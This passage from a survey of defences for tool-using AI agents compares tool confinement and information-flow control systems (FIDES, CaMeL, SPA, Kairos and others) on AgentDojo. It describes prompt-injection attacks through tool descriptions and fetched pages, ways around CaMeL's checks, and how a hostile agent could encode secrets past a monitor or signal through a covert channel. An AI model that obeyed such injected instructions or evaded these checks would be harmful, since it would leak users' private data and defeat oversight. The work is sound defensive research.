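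The study covers a single system, which the researchers' own organisation runs. The design also lets an agent read everything its user's credential gives access to, which may be far more than the task requires. In the household example, a balance tool with no account argument could return balances only for the accounts that the family's bank credential covers. This limits what the model can leak, but it could still email the family's own balance to a stranger.

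### The text a confined tool still supplies

A confined tool's results and description still go to the model. A hostile author whose tool can no longer open files or connect to his own server can instead write instructions to the model in that text.

*AgentBound* describes two attacks of this kind. In a rug pull, a server behaves well until users trust it, then changes its tool's description. In the paper's example, a forecast tool's description changes after its third use to tell the agent to read a configuration file and retrieve keys. In a puppet attack, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another, for instance by altering the address the agent gives to a page fetcher. A sandbox stops the rug pull if no tool may read the configuration file, but it doesn't stop the puppet attack if the page fetcher may contact any address.

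Confinement thus pushes the author of a hostile tool towards the method a stranger already uses, which is to put instructions in text the model reads. But the tool's author has an advantage over the stranger. The agent sees a stranger's web page only if it fetches it, whereas an installed tool's description is normally in the prompt from the start, even for tasks unrelated to the tool.

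## The case for controlling what the model passes between tools

Confining the tools still lets an attacker move data through the model, so some researchers restrict that route. In their approach, called flow control, software outside the model checks each tool call just before it runs and allows or refuses it based on where the data in the call came from. The model may still follow injected instructions, but the software will refuse the call that would send the data out. The main advantage of flow control is that it doesn't depend on the model resisting those instructions.

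Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, give another reason to decide just before the call runs. In their example, a user installs a skill, a package of written instructions and code for an agent. The code sends a mail with whatever body the model supplies, and the instructions tell the model how to write the body. A harmless version prescribes a fixed template, while a malicious version with exactly the same code tells the model to copy a password from the conversation into the body. Li and colleagues prove that if a review before installation judges the two versions alike, it cannot safely exempt either one from later checks. Just before the call runs, the host program has the actual body, the user's request and a record of what the agent has read, and it can still stop the mail.

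### Labels and the check before each call

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how labels work in an agent. The secrecy part of a label lists who may read a piece of data. The integrity part records whether the data is trusted, meaning that no attacker could have written or altered it. In the household example, the balance is trusted and only the two parents may read it, while a stranger's web page is untrusted and anyone may read it.

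When the agent derives new data *z* from *x* and *y*, the host program combines their labels:

- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)
- *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are trusted

Combining data never loosens a restriction. If the parents and a teacher may read a school letter, but only the parents may read the balance, then only the parents may read a note that draws on both. If the letter is untrusted, the note is untrusted too. Computer scientists call a set of labels ordered this way a lattice, and in 1976 Dorothy Denning proposed using lattices to control the flow of information.

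An ordinary program shows which inputs went into which output, but a language model doesn't. The safe default is therefore to give everything the model writes the combined label of everything in its prompt.

The host program then compares the labels on each call with the rules for the tool. Two rules cover most cases:

- *Trusted action*: the call may run only if the model decided on it in a context that contains nothing untrusted. The rule can also require particular arguments to be trusted.
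- *Permitted flow*: a call that sends data *d* to a set of recipients *R* may run only if *R* ⊆ readers(*d*), that is, if every recipient may already read the data.

The permitted-flow rule alone doesn't stop prompt injection, but it limits the damage. An injected instruction could make the agent mail the balance to one of the parents, but not to the attacker. The trusted-action rule alone lets users share their own secrets on purpose. If a parent asks the agent to send the balance to an accountant, and the agent has read nothing untrusted, the host program can assume the parent meant it.

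*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the trusted-action rule to tools that change something, such as one that deletes files. Calls that send data out can run if they satisfy either rule. Calls that neither change anything nor send data out, such as reading a file, can always run.

### Labelling everything the model has read

The simplest design gives the whole conversation one label, which can only become more restrictive:

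1. The host program labels the user's message as trusted and readable by anyone.
2. When a tool returns a result, the host program labels the result, adds it to the conversation and combines the two labels.
3. When the model writes a tool call, the host program gives the call and all its arguments the conversation's label.
4. It checks that label against the tool's rules, and runs the call only if the call passes.

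Suppose a parent tells the household assistant: "read my landlord's web page, then mail the landlord my balance".

| Step | Conversation after the step: integrity | Conversation after the step: who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The parent makes the request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The page fetcher returns the landlord's page | Untrusted | Anyone |
| The balance tool returns the balance | Untrusted | The two parents |
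| The model writes a mail to the landlord | The host program refuses the call | |

The email breaks the trusted-action rule because the model wrote it after reading an untrusted page. It also breaks the permitted-flow rule because the landlord is not allowed to read the balance. The host program would block the email even if the page were harmless, because all it records about the page is that the model read text from outside. The forecast attack on the household fails for the same reason. An email giving the other parent the balance would still go through, because both parents are allowed to read it.

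If the agent had emailed the balance before fetching the page, the conversation would still have been trusted and the email would have been allowed. But a model that isn't given the labels has no reason to choose that order.

Costa and colleagues prove that this design can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. This means that if the same sequence of tool calls runs on two versions of the family's data that differ only in their secrets, everything an outsider can see afterwards is the same. The agent therefore can't copy a secret to a place where an outsider can read it. The outsider may still learn something from which calls the agent makes, for example if it mails the landlord only when the balance is high enough.

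The proof treats the model as a fixed function from prompts to outputs. It assumes that an attacker may control the data a tool fetches, but not the tool's description. The host program derives each result's label from the data the tool can read, so it needs a correct list of what each tool reads and writes.

Costa and colleagues tested the protection on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. The benchmark also has 36 attacker goals, which it plants as instructions in the data that the tools return. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded when the agent had no protection, and none succeeded when the whole conversation was labelled and the rules were switched on. These counts exclude cases that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks but the researchers, on inspection, did not. The protected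 agent also completed far fewer ordinary tasks in three of the four settings.

One way to lose fewer tasks is to narrow down what influenced the model. Costa and colleagues cite a method by Siddiqui and others that looks for the part of the prompt that mattered and regenerates the answer from that part alone. The answer then needs only that part's label.

PACE compares each argument with values recorded from earlier results and looks for known secrets, including copies in some standard encodings. Li and colleagues take this approach because they think it impractical to carry labels through tools whose inner workings the host program cannot see. The search misses paraphrased secrets. In tests on eight benchmarks with three families of models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate of all the defences in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. It reduced the share of tasks completed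 by at most three percentage points. However, the tested version can restore calls that one of its own checks has blocked, and the full proofs apply only to a stricter version that the researchers did not test.

### FIDES: values that the planning model does not read

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps an untrusted page out of the conversation so that the page doesn't restrict everything that follows. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern, proposed by Willison in 2023, which separates the model that plans from a model that reads untrusted text.

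Suppose a parent asks the assistant to summarise the landlord's page and mail the summary to a neighbour. FIDES handles the request as follows:

1. The page fetcher returns the page. Adding it would make the conversation untrusted, so the host program stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks for a summary of that variable. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and writes one. The host program stores the summary in another variable, also with an untrusted label.
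3. The planning model writes a call to the mail sender with the neighbour's address and the name of the summary variable.
4. The host program replaces the name with the summary and checks the call. Nothing untrusted has reached the planning model, so the decision to send the mail is trusted, and so is the address. The body is untrusted, which the rule for the mail sender can allow.

An instruction on the page can still spoil the summary, for example by telling the second model to leave it empty, but the instruction can't add a recipient or start another call. FIDES hides data from the planning model only when the data would make the conversation's label more restrictive, so the model still sees trusted parts of a result, such as the date of a bank transaction.

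Some tasks depend on what the hidden text contains. If a parent asks the assistant to put any meeting requested in the last three emails into the calendar, the planning model's next step depends on whether the emails contain such a request. The planning model can open the variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label. It can also have the second model return a yes or no and open only that answer. FIDES includes a value's type in its label, so a rule can let an untrusted yes or no influence a later call while blocking an untrusted paragraph from doing so. An attacker who controls the emails then contributes only one bit to the decision.

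FIDES gives the same guarantee of explicit secrecy as the simpler design. According to Kolluri and colleagues, FIDES and CaMeL both assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trusted and only outside data may be hostile. They exclude attacks through a tool's description, one of the methods a confined hostile tool can still use.

The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking them. Costa and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2024 and published the results in May 2025.

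| Model and design | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation labelled | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, no protection | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, whole conversation labelled | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

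No attack succeeded against FIDES either when its rules were enforced, but 21 succeeded without them, because the planning model could read an untrusted variable and then continue as usual. Hiding untrusted text from the model removes most of the danger, and the rules block the remaining attacks.

FIDES completed more tasks than the simpler design in every area except travel. Many travel tasks need only tools that the rules allow in an untrusted conversation, so hiding the data brings no benefit and gives the model more chances to mishandle variables. The reasoning model o1 handled variables better than GPT-4o. Part of the loss in banking is intended, because many of those tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and an injected instruction also relies on the agent obeying text it reads.

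The experiment tested secrecy less thoroughly than integrity. Costa and colleagues had to add the labels themselves because AgentDojo has none, and in the tests FIDES hid only untrusted data, not secret data. The rules for outgoing messages did check who could read them, and also blocked any message containing an untrusted link.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing these agents with an unprotected one is unfair to flow control, because in practice an agent without labels has to ask a person before every call that could do harm. They counted how often each agent needed approval on AgentDojo, assuming the person approves. With o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, an agent without labels needed 48.2 approvals on average across all the tasks it completed. Labelling the whole conversation reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8, with similar numbers of tasks completed.

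Prudentia is a version of FIDES that tells the planning model about the labels and rules. The model can then look for a plan that passes the checks, such as mailing the landlord before opening his page. It can also ask the user to vouch for text once, instead of asking for approval of each later call. If an email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question rather than ten.

When the agents ran on o3-mini with nobody available to approve anything, the agent without labels completed 24.3% of tasks, the agent that labelled the whole conversation completed 35.5%, FIDES completed 50.1% and Prudentia completed 59.1%. This is good evidence that labels save people work. But it assumes that the user never approves a malicious call or vouches for a malicious text, and users are more likely to make these mistakes when an agent asks often.

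### CaMeL: a plan fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, also uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted text. The difference is that its planning model writes the whole plan in advance, as a program:

1. The planning model receives the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes code that calls the tools.
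2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the code and makes the calls.
3. When the code needs something from untrusted text, such as an address on a web page, a second model without tools reads the text and returns the value.
4. Every value carries permissions that depend on its sources, and the interpreter updates them as the code computes new values.
5. Before each call to a sensitive tool, the interpreter checks the permissions on the arguments.

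For the request about the landlord, the planning model might write this program:

```
page = fetch_page(landlord_site)
show_user(page)
balance = get_balance()
address = find_contact("landlord")
send_mail(address, balance)
```

Suppose the mail tool requires the address to come from a trusted source, unless the address's owner is already allowed to read the body. The address comes from the family's own contacts, which the family trusts, so the interpreter sends the mail. The agent fetched the landlord's page earlier, but nothing on the page could change the program or the address. FIDES would also allow the mail, as long as the planning model had not read the page.

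Suppose the landlord isn't in the contacts. The fourth line then asks the second model to find an email address on the page. An attacker who has altered the page can put his own address there, and the program will run as planned, with the attacker's address in the call. Fixing the plan doesn't prevent this, but the permissions do, because the interpreter stops mail to an address that came from an untrusted page. It would also stop the mail if the address were genuine, which is an example of overblocking.

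Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, measured how many attacks the fixed plan blocks by itself. AgentDojo's banking tests pair 16 user tasks with nine attacks, for 144 combinations. In 97 of them, the attack needs a call that a plan for the user's task would not contain. If a parent only wants a summary of recent payments, for example, the plan has no step that sends money. In the other 47, the plan could contain the calls the attack needs, so the defence depends on the permissions.

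A fixed plan can also fail to protect the agent if it lets data choose which tools to call. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With its permission checks off, CaMeL sometimes wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool that instruction named, so the file controlled what the fixed program did.

The CaMeL paper does not prove that the system's checks are sound, and Garby and colleagues found two ways around them. The first uses a branch that the program skips. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a secret balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable stays "yes" and CaMeL still treats it as public, although it now reveals the balance. The second leak arises when a check stops a program and CaMeL tries again. CaMeL does not track permissions in the code that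 manages these attempts, and whether an attempt fails can depend on a secret. Each attempt reveals at most one bit, but enough attempts can reveal the whole secret.

These flaws don't refute the design, but they mean that its guarantee depends on how well it is implemented. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the CaMeL paper as peer-reviewed and the FIDES paper as an unrefereed preprint, although the FIDES paper contains the formal proof.

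### Splitting the carrier: IsolateGPT

A host program can also give each tool its own model, so no single model reads everything. *IsolateGPT*, first posted in March 2024, is an early design of this kind. A central hub takes the user's request, and each application runs in its own isolated process, called a spoke, with its own model and memory.

Suppose a user wants to email a file from a cloud drive. The hub starts the email spoke, whose model plans the steps and finds that it needs the drive. Ordinary software in the spoke then asks the hub for a connection to the drive's spoke, which the hub makes only with the user's permission. According to *IsolateGPT* (2024), software rather than a model exchanges messages between the hub and spokes, in a defined form.

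A malicious application therefore can't read another application's conversation or put text directly into it. This design also assumes less about tools than FIDES and CaMeL do, because it isolates the applications as well as the models. In the household example, the model that reads the forecast would not have the balance in its prompt, and the user would see a request before the mail spoke could obtain the balance.

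Splitting the model makes the carrier smaller, but the hub still has its own model, which carries data between spokes. As *ACE* (2025) explains, the hub adds each spoke's output to its model's prompt, and the model then decides what to do next. An injected instruction in the forecast spoke's output can therefore reach the model that manages all the other spokes. IsolateGPT has no labels to record that the instruction came from outside, so much depends on how users respond when it asks for permission.

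### Conversations with labels: the LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues combine separate conversations with labels in the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for writing agents. FIDES and CaMeL build the division between a planning model and a reading model into their architecture, but in the LLMbda calculus a programmer creates it with two commands. "Fork" makes a temporary copy of the conversation, runs part of the program in it and then restores the original. "Clear" empties a conversation.

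A program can read the landlord's page safely by forking the conversation, clearing the copy, giving the page to the model there and returning only the answer, so the page never enters the main conversation. The answer keeps its untrusted label, so the program can't use the separate conversation to get the landlord's words treated as trusted.

Every value and every conversation has a label, and the interpreter updates the labels at each step. It also stops a program when a branch that depends on a secret would write to a public conversation. This closes the kind of gap that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's handling of skipped branches.

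The main theorem concerns a property called noninterference. Imagine an observer who may see public data only, and run the same program twice with different secrets. A language model answers at random, so the observer may see different results even if the secrets stay the same. Noninterference therefore compares the probabilities of what he sees. For programs that always finish, Garby and colleagues prove that changing the secrets doesn't change these probabilities at all. For programs that may run forever or stop at a failed check, they prove a limit:

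Δ ≤ (*p* + *q*) / 2

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the two runs don't finish, and Δ measures how far apart the observer's probabilities are, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. If the runs fail to finish 2% and 4% of the time, Δ is at most 0.03. The theorem also covers flows through the program's choices, which explicit secrecy leaves out. It holds for every program in the language, including programs that the model writes while the agent runs, and the researchers checked the proof by computer.

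Useful agents sometimes have to treat untrusted data as trusted. The calculus has a separate command for this, "endorse", so that a reviewer can find every place it happens. In one example, a model sorts an incoming email into a fixed set of categories, and the program endorses the category for use as the subject of a reply. With eight categories, the email's writer can influence at most three bits of the subject. The researchers prove that endorsing data never weakens the protection of secrets. But endorsing can let an attacker influence an action that needs trusted data, such as a payment.

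Garby and colleagues then wrote an agent in the language, called Randori, and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori first tries out its plan on an imitation of the bank, where it can make and correct mistakes without reading anything untrusted, and then runs the plan on the benchmark's bank. They also ran CaMeL on the same tasks, with its permission checks on and off. Each agent attempted the 16 tasks three times without an attack, for a total of 48 attempts per agent.

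| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, of 48 attempts | Successful attacks, of attacked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 | 1 of 240 |
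| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 | 0 of 357 |

CaMeL's checks stopped every attack but kept it from completing almost half of the tasks. Garby and colleagues cite a similar result from Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, who tested CaMeL and their own system on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. CaMeL completed seven with its checks on. Their system completed 15 with its checks off and eight with them on.

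Randori appears to avoid this drawback, but the comparison favours it because its rules are a subset of CaMeL's, so they forbid less, and its plans may endorse untrusted data. With so few tasks, the margins of error are about 19 to 27 percentage points either way, so the true gap between the agents could be much smaller or larger. CaMeL's totals are lower because some of its attacked runs failed to complete.

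Even with its checks off, CaMeL let through only five attacks in 622 runs. Fixing the plan in advance stops nearly all the benchmark's attacks, so labels add little there. Labels matter most in cases like the address on the landlord's page, where the plan depends on data an attacker can write.

In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with instructions to pay him. Randori endorsed the contents and paid. Without endorsement, the attacks would have failed, but Randori also could not have paid a genuine bill from a file.

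If a plan contains no endorsement, Garby and colleagues' guarantee holds even when an attacker fully controls the model, because the plan can act only through the tools and the tools check the labels. The developer must label each source correctly and put a check on every tool that could do harm. In the experiments, the tools were functions written in the calculus, so the interpreter tracked everything they read and wrote. A real tool runs outside the interpreter, which can't track what the tool does with data after the call passes the check.

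## Whether flow control needs confined tools

In Garby and Gordon's calculus, sensitive tools check labels themselves. A host program can't rely on third-party tools to do this, so it needs to know where each tool can send the data it receives.

### Two conditions that together keep data in

Private data can't reach an outsider through a tool call if two conditions hold:

1. The tool can send data only to the recipients that its declared function names.
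2. The host program runs the call only if all of those recipients may read the data.

Let *reach* be everyone the tool can actually send the data *d* to, and let *declared* be the recipients that its declared function names for this call. Then:

- reach ⊆ declared, because confinement leaves the tool no other exits
- declared ⊆ readers(*d*), because the host program checked the labels
- therefore reach ⊆ readers(*d*)

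The argument depends on correct labels and a reliable host program. It covers only copied data, not what an outsider could infer from which calls the agent makes.

Suppose the household uses flow control but doesn't confine its code runner. The host program lists the code runner as an internal tool with no recipients, so its rules let the model call it at any time. The forecast contains an instruction to write a program that opens a network connection and sends the balance to a stranger. If the model follows it, the call to the code runner passes the check because the tool has no listed recipients.

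If the household instead confines every tool but doesn't check labels, the attacker can use the mail sender, as in the original example. *LACUNA* (2026) describes this gap in existing products. It says that tool protocols such as MCP check each tool in a combination separately, and that policies listing permitted resources can't limit what flows inside a permitted operation.

Several researchers therefore recommend using both flow control and confinement. Wang and colleagues write that flow tracking "must be paired with access control and execution boundaries", and *ChainCaps* (2026), which tracks the destinations each value may still reach, calls its approach complementary to systems such as AgentBound. But a recommendation to use both does not show that flow control fails without confinement.

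### Treating every unconfined tool as an exit

Flow control can keep its guarantee without a sandbox if the host program treats every unconfined tool as able to send its input to anyone. The code runner caused a leak only because the host program listed it as internal. If the tool is instead treated as able to reach anyone, *declared* includes everyone, *reach* can't be larger, and the label check lets the tool receive only public data.

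This reply works only for data the tool gets from the agent. An unconfined tool can also send out data it fetches or reads itself, before the host program has anything to label. Flow control therefore works only if such a tool is trusted or confined.

For other tools, confinement lets the family give private data to code they don't trust. Suppose they install an unknown developer's budgeting tool, which turns a list of payments into a chart. If the tool has no network access and can't keep anything between calls, the host program can give it the payments and label the chart as private. Otherwise, it must withhold the payments.

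Confining tools makes a large difference when the host program labels the whole conversation. Suppose the model has read the balance, which only the parents and the bank may see. The table shows which tools the model can still call if the host program treats every unconfined tool as an exit.

| Tool | Unconfined | Confined |
|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | Refused | Allowed |
| File reader | Refused | Allowed |
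| Code runner | Refused | Allowed |
| Weather forecast | Refused | Refused |
| Web page fetcher | Refused | Refused |
| Mail sender | Refused | Allowed only to the parents or the bank |

The forecast tool stays blocked even when the family confines it, because it sends its request to a service that is not allowed to read the balance. Confinement makes the three tools at the top usable because it limits who can receive the data, and all of those recipients are already allowed to read it.

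Longer tasks give sensitive labels more time to spread. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without running a language model. They divided tasks of 20 tool calls among five agents, marked some calls as sources of sensitive data and measured the share of calls that introduced such data or ran after the agent had received it. With four sensitive calls, routing messages through a central agent instead of directly between agents raised that share by about five percentage points. Using more agents slowed the spread, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents.

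The simulation had no way to remove a label, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that arranging the agents well isn't enough to prevent the loss. If every tool counted as an exit, the host program would have to refuse every call that ran with a sensitive label. Confinement is therefore one way to keep flow control usable, although it doesn't stop the labels from spreading.

A host program also needs a default for tools that nobody has described yet. *APPA* (2026) proposes partial labels for these tools' data, which registered rules later resolve within fixed limits. This lets an operator add labels gradually.

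### Tools on someone else's server

The user can't confine a tool that runs on its maker's server, so the host program has to treat the tool as an exit. It has to count the maker, and anyone the maker might pass the data on to, as recipients of everything in the call. The tool can't open the family's files, so the label check covers everything it gets from their computer.

How much this restricts the family depends on what the service needs. The bank already has the balance, so sending it an account number reveals little. The forecast service needs only a place name, which the host program can send if the label permits. A remote budgeting service needs the payments, so the family must accept the service's operator as a reader, find a program they can run in their own sandbox, or do without the chart.

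Labels also can't protect data that a service already holds. A mail provider may store years of messages, and the host program can't control what the provider does with them.

For many agents, the model runs on someone else's server and receives the whole prompt. The provider may therefore read anything the model may read, so the family has to include the provider among the readers even if the tools are confined.

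### The model as Lampson's untrusted program

Lampson's rules caught little when the tool was the confined program, because they exempt the caller, and the caller's arguments came from the model. They fit better if the model is the confined program, which his definition allows because he wanted to confine "an arbitrary program". The user is then the customer who owns the data, and the host program acts as the operating system, which the customer has to trust. Exempting the caller is harmless again, because the model may tell the user anything.

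The tools are now programs that a confined program calls, so under the transitivity rule each must be either confined or trusted. Lampson's two requirements for trust, not leaking the data and not helping a confined program leak it, match the two conditions above. A tool with a hidden connection may leak the data itself. A mail tool that only sends what it is given doesn't, but it helps the model leak by delivering whatever the model writes, so it counts as trusted only if something checks its mail first.

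This is a stronger argument for confining tools than the original reading gave. If prompt injection makes the model untrustworthy, restricting its calls isn't enough when a tool it calls is unrestricted. But one boundary around the model and all its tools would also confine everything the model calls, so the rule doesn't require a separate sandbox for each tool.

Even then, the model may be able to signal through a permitted action, for example by choosing one of two messages. Lampson accepted such channels if their capacity was small. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* argues that low capacity doesn't necessarily limit the harm when the confined program can reason about what to send.

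In the classical setting, the customer can multiply a channel's capacity by the number of messages to get an upper limit on the leak. An ordinary program has no reason to spend that capacity on the most damaging fact. A learnt agent might, and it and the recipient may know enough about the world to settle on the same fact without discussing it. If the fact is whether someone will default on a loan, its value fits in one bit. The paper says that a small leak implies small harm only if at least one of three things is true:

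- The sender doesn't choose strategically.
- Sender and recipient lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact.
- The channel carries less information than the most harmful fact contains.

The paper offers an argument but no experiment, so it doesn't show how often models do this. But an attacker using prompt injection doesn't need to rely on shared knowledge, because he can write in the injected text which fact he wants and how to signal it.

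### SPA: checked plans and optional containers

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) combines labels with a way to confine individual tools. Like CaMeL, SPA fixes a plan before any tool runs, but its planning language is much smaller. A plan can retrieve a stored result, call a tool, have a second model read some text, show something to the user, branch or loop. It can't do arithmetic or build text from templates, so a checker can determine from the plan alone which values each step uses.

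The checker goes through the whole plan in advance. For each step, it combines the labels of the inputs with the label of any decision that determines whether the step runs. Every tool *f* has a highest permitted level of secrecy, *C*in(*f*), and a lowest permitted level of trust, *I*in(*f*). For a step whose combined inputs have secrecy *C* and trust *I*, the call passes if:

*C* ⊑ *C*in(*f*) and *I*in(*f*) ⊑ *I*

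Here ⊑ means "no higher than" in the relevant order. If any call fails, SPA rejects the entire plan and doesn't ask the planner for another. Variables set inside a branch disappear when the branch ends. These choices block the two ways around CaMeL's checks that Garby and colleagues found. A tool error during execution can still end the plan early, which may reveal something about the data.

SPA can run each tool in the agent's own process or in a temporary container. The container has no network access, a read-only file system and a time limit, and the tool inside exchanges only structured text with the host program. A budgeting tool could run this way, but a mail tool couldn't send anything without network access.

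Confinement affects the labels through the value of *C*in(*f*). An operator could allow private data into the budgeting tool if it runs in a container, but only public data if it doesn't. Girrens and Wang trust the operator to set this value correctly. They also trust the user's request and the link between each tool's name and its code.

They don't trust the tools. In their threat model, a hostile tool may have a misleading description, return any output and otherwise behave arbitrarily. This is a much stronger attacker than FIDES and CaMeL assume. It makes the container more important than the word "optional" suggests, because a hostile tool in the agent's own process could read stored values directly, without a call that passes the check.

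*SPA* defines a safe plan as one in which every step meets these rules, and describes an algorithm that checks them. It states no theorem about what outsiders can learn. The composition argument gives a reason to expect the design to work if the operator confines each tool as its settings require, but it isn't a proof about the software.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. They also split each task across several requests, because an agent that keeps results can store an attacker's text during one request and use it in a later one. SPA stores each result with its label and shows the planner only a description of the result. The table gives averages over the four areas, weighted by the number of attacks in each.

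| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single request | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

In the single-request test with the checks off, four of 949 attacks succeeded, all on one banking task. Three made payments and one changed a password. The checks stopped all four but also rejected about half of the plans, usually because a step used a tool's untrusted output in an action that required trusted data. In the multi-request test, AgentDojo counted two attacks as successful although SPA had rejected the plan.

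SPA can also hide the tools' descriptions from the planner, so that a hostile tool can't use its description to influence the plan. The planner works with imagined tools, and another step matches those to real ones. That matching failed about three times in four, and the agent completed only 14.1% of single-request tasks even with the label checks off.

The experiments don't test the containers, because AgentDojo's attacks put text into the results of simulated tools and none uses a tool that opens a hidden connection. The experiments do show the drawbacks of the labels, and that a fixed plan already stops most of these attacks without them. The case for combining labels with confinement still rests on reasoning rather than test results.

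### Kairos: one boundary around the whole agent

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's host program, the tools and the agent's memory inside one virtual machine, and places a monitor outside it. The agent has three channels through the boundary: a file channel to the user's working folder, a network channel to the internet, and a control channel to the user, who gives the task and receives the answer.

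The monitor acts on whatever crosses the boundary, regardless of which program caused it. A file write looks the same whether it comes from a tool call, a shell command or a script the agent wrote. The code runner's hidden connection would therefore go through the monitor like any other request.

Hempel and colleagues give three guarantees, which hold even if the agent is hostile:

1. Every action with an effect outside the boundary goes through the monitor.
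2. No such effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. Nobody outside can observe an effect that the monitor refuses.

These guarantees give the monitor control of the exits, but they don't ensure that it decides correctly. To guide its decisions, Kairos uses a policy that specifies which sources are trusted, which data is sensitive and who may receive that data. The monitor allows an action if the values that control it, such as an address, come from a trusted source and the policy permits its data to go to that destination. It refuses anything an explicit rule forbids and defers the rest to a person or a language model.

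The agent can keep working while an action is deferred. In the paper's example, an online guide tells a programming agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a new version of the project. This could be ordinary setup, so the monitor keeps the change in a copy of the folder and the agent continues. When the agent saves a version, the script tries to send out the user's private key. The policy blocks the request, and the decision-maker now has good reason to discard the script. The monitor can delay some network requests in the same way, but if the agent needs the reply, the monitor must decide at once.

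The guarantees depend on three assumptions: the agent has no channels apart from the monitored ones, the host computer and the monitor work correctly, and the model provider doesn't collude with the attacker. The monitor logs all traffic to the provider but doesn't block it. The assumption about the provider would also fail in practice if an attacker could collect data through their own account there. Running the model inside the boundary removes the need for this assumption.

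Kairos can't follow data through the model. Its prototype compares outgoing values with what the agent has read, ignoring differences in capitalisation and spacing. If a hostile agent encodes the balance before sending it, the monitor won't detect it. Mail to a stranger would still wait for a decision because the address has no trusted source. But the agent could send the encoded balance to a permitted destination. Hempel and colleagues accept that only the three guarantees hold against such an agent.

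On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded in 47.0% of cases without a defence and in 2.7% with Kairos. When nobody attacked, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without a defence. With CaMeL, fewer attacks succeeded (0.2%), but the agent completed only 38.0% of tasks. When Kairos refused every deferred action instead of sending it to a second model, the completion rate fell to 42.7%, with no measurable change in successful attacks. The policy therefore provided most of the protection, while the second model kept the policy from blocking useful work.

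Kairos did less well when the attacker could rewrite the attack text after each failure. In that test, with a weaker model, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The attacks that still succeeded exploited tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document, so the decision-maker mistook the attacker's instructions for the user's.

These results come from benchmarks with simulated tools, so there was no virtual machine to monitor. Instead, an adapter gave Kairos the tool name and arguments for each call, which is more than the real boundary would reveal. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once. They tested the real boundary only for speed and found delays of about one to two milliseconds per operation. The experiments therefore support the policy and the decision-maker more strongly than the claim that one boundary can replace separate ones.

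### Limiting what one session combines

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits what an agent can do in a session instead of tracking individual pieces of data. The agent may have any two of three abilities: processing untrusted input (A), accessing private data or sensitive systems (B), and changing things or communicating externally (C). If it needs all three and can't start afresh with an empty prompt, a person or another reliable check must supervise it.

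The rule builds on Willison's three conditions, but property C also includes changes that send nothing out, such as deleting a file. Meta applies the rule to a travel assistant that has A and B because it searches the web and knows the user's private details. Meta restricts C by requiring confirmation before the assistant books or pays, and by letting it open only web addresses supplied by trusted sources, not ones it has written itself. The limit on addresses stops the model from leaking a bank balance by hiding it in an address.

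An agent can sometimes change its combination of capabilities during a session. Meta describes one that searches the internet without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate when it turns to internal systems. The order matters because the agent may have read an injected instruction by then, but it can no longer follow it by sending data out.

Such a switch needs confinement, as Willison's advice does, because a tool with an undeclared way to send data out would still give the session property C. Meta suggests that MCP tools could declare which properties they bring, but a hostile tool could make a false declaration, so someone has to enforce the declarations.

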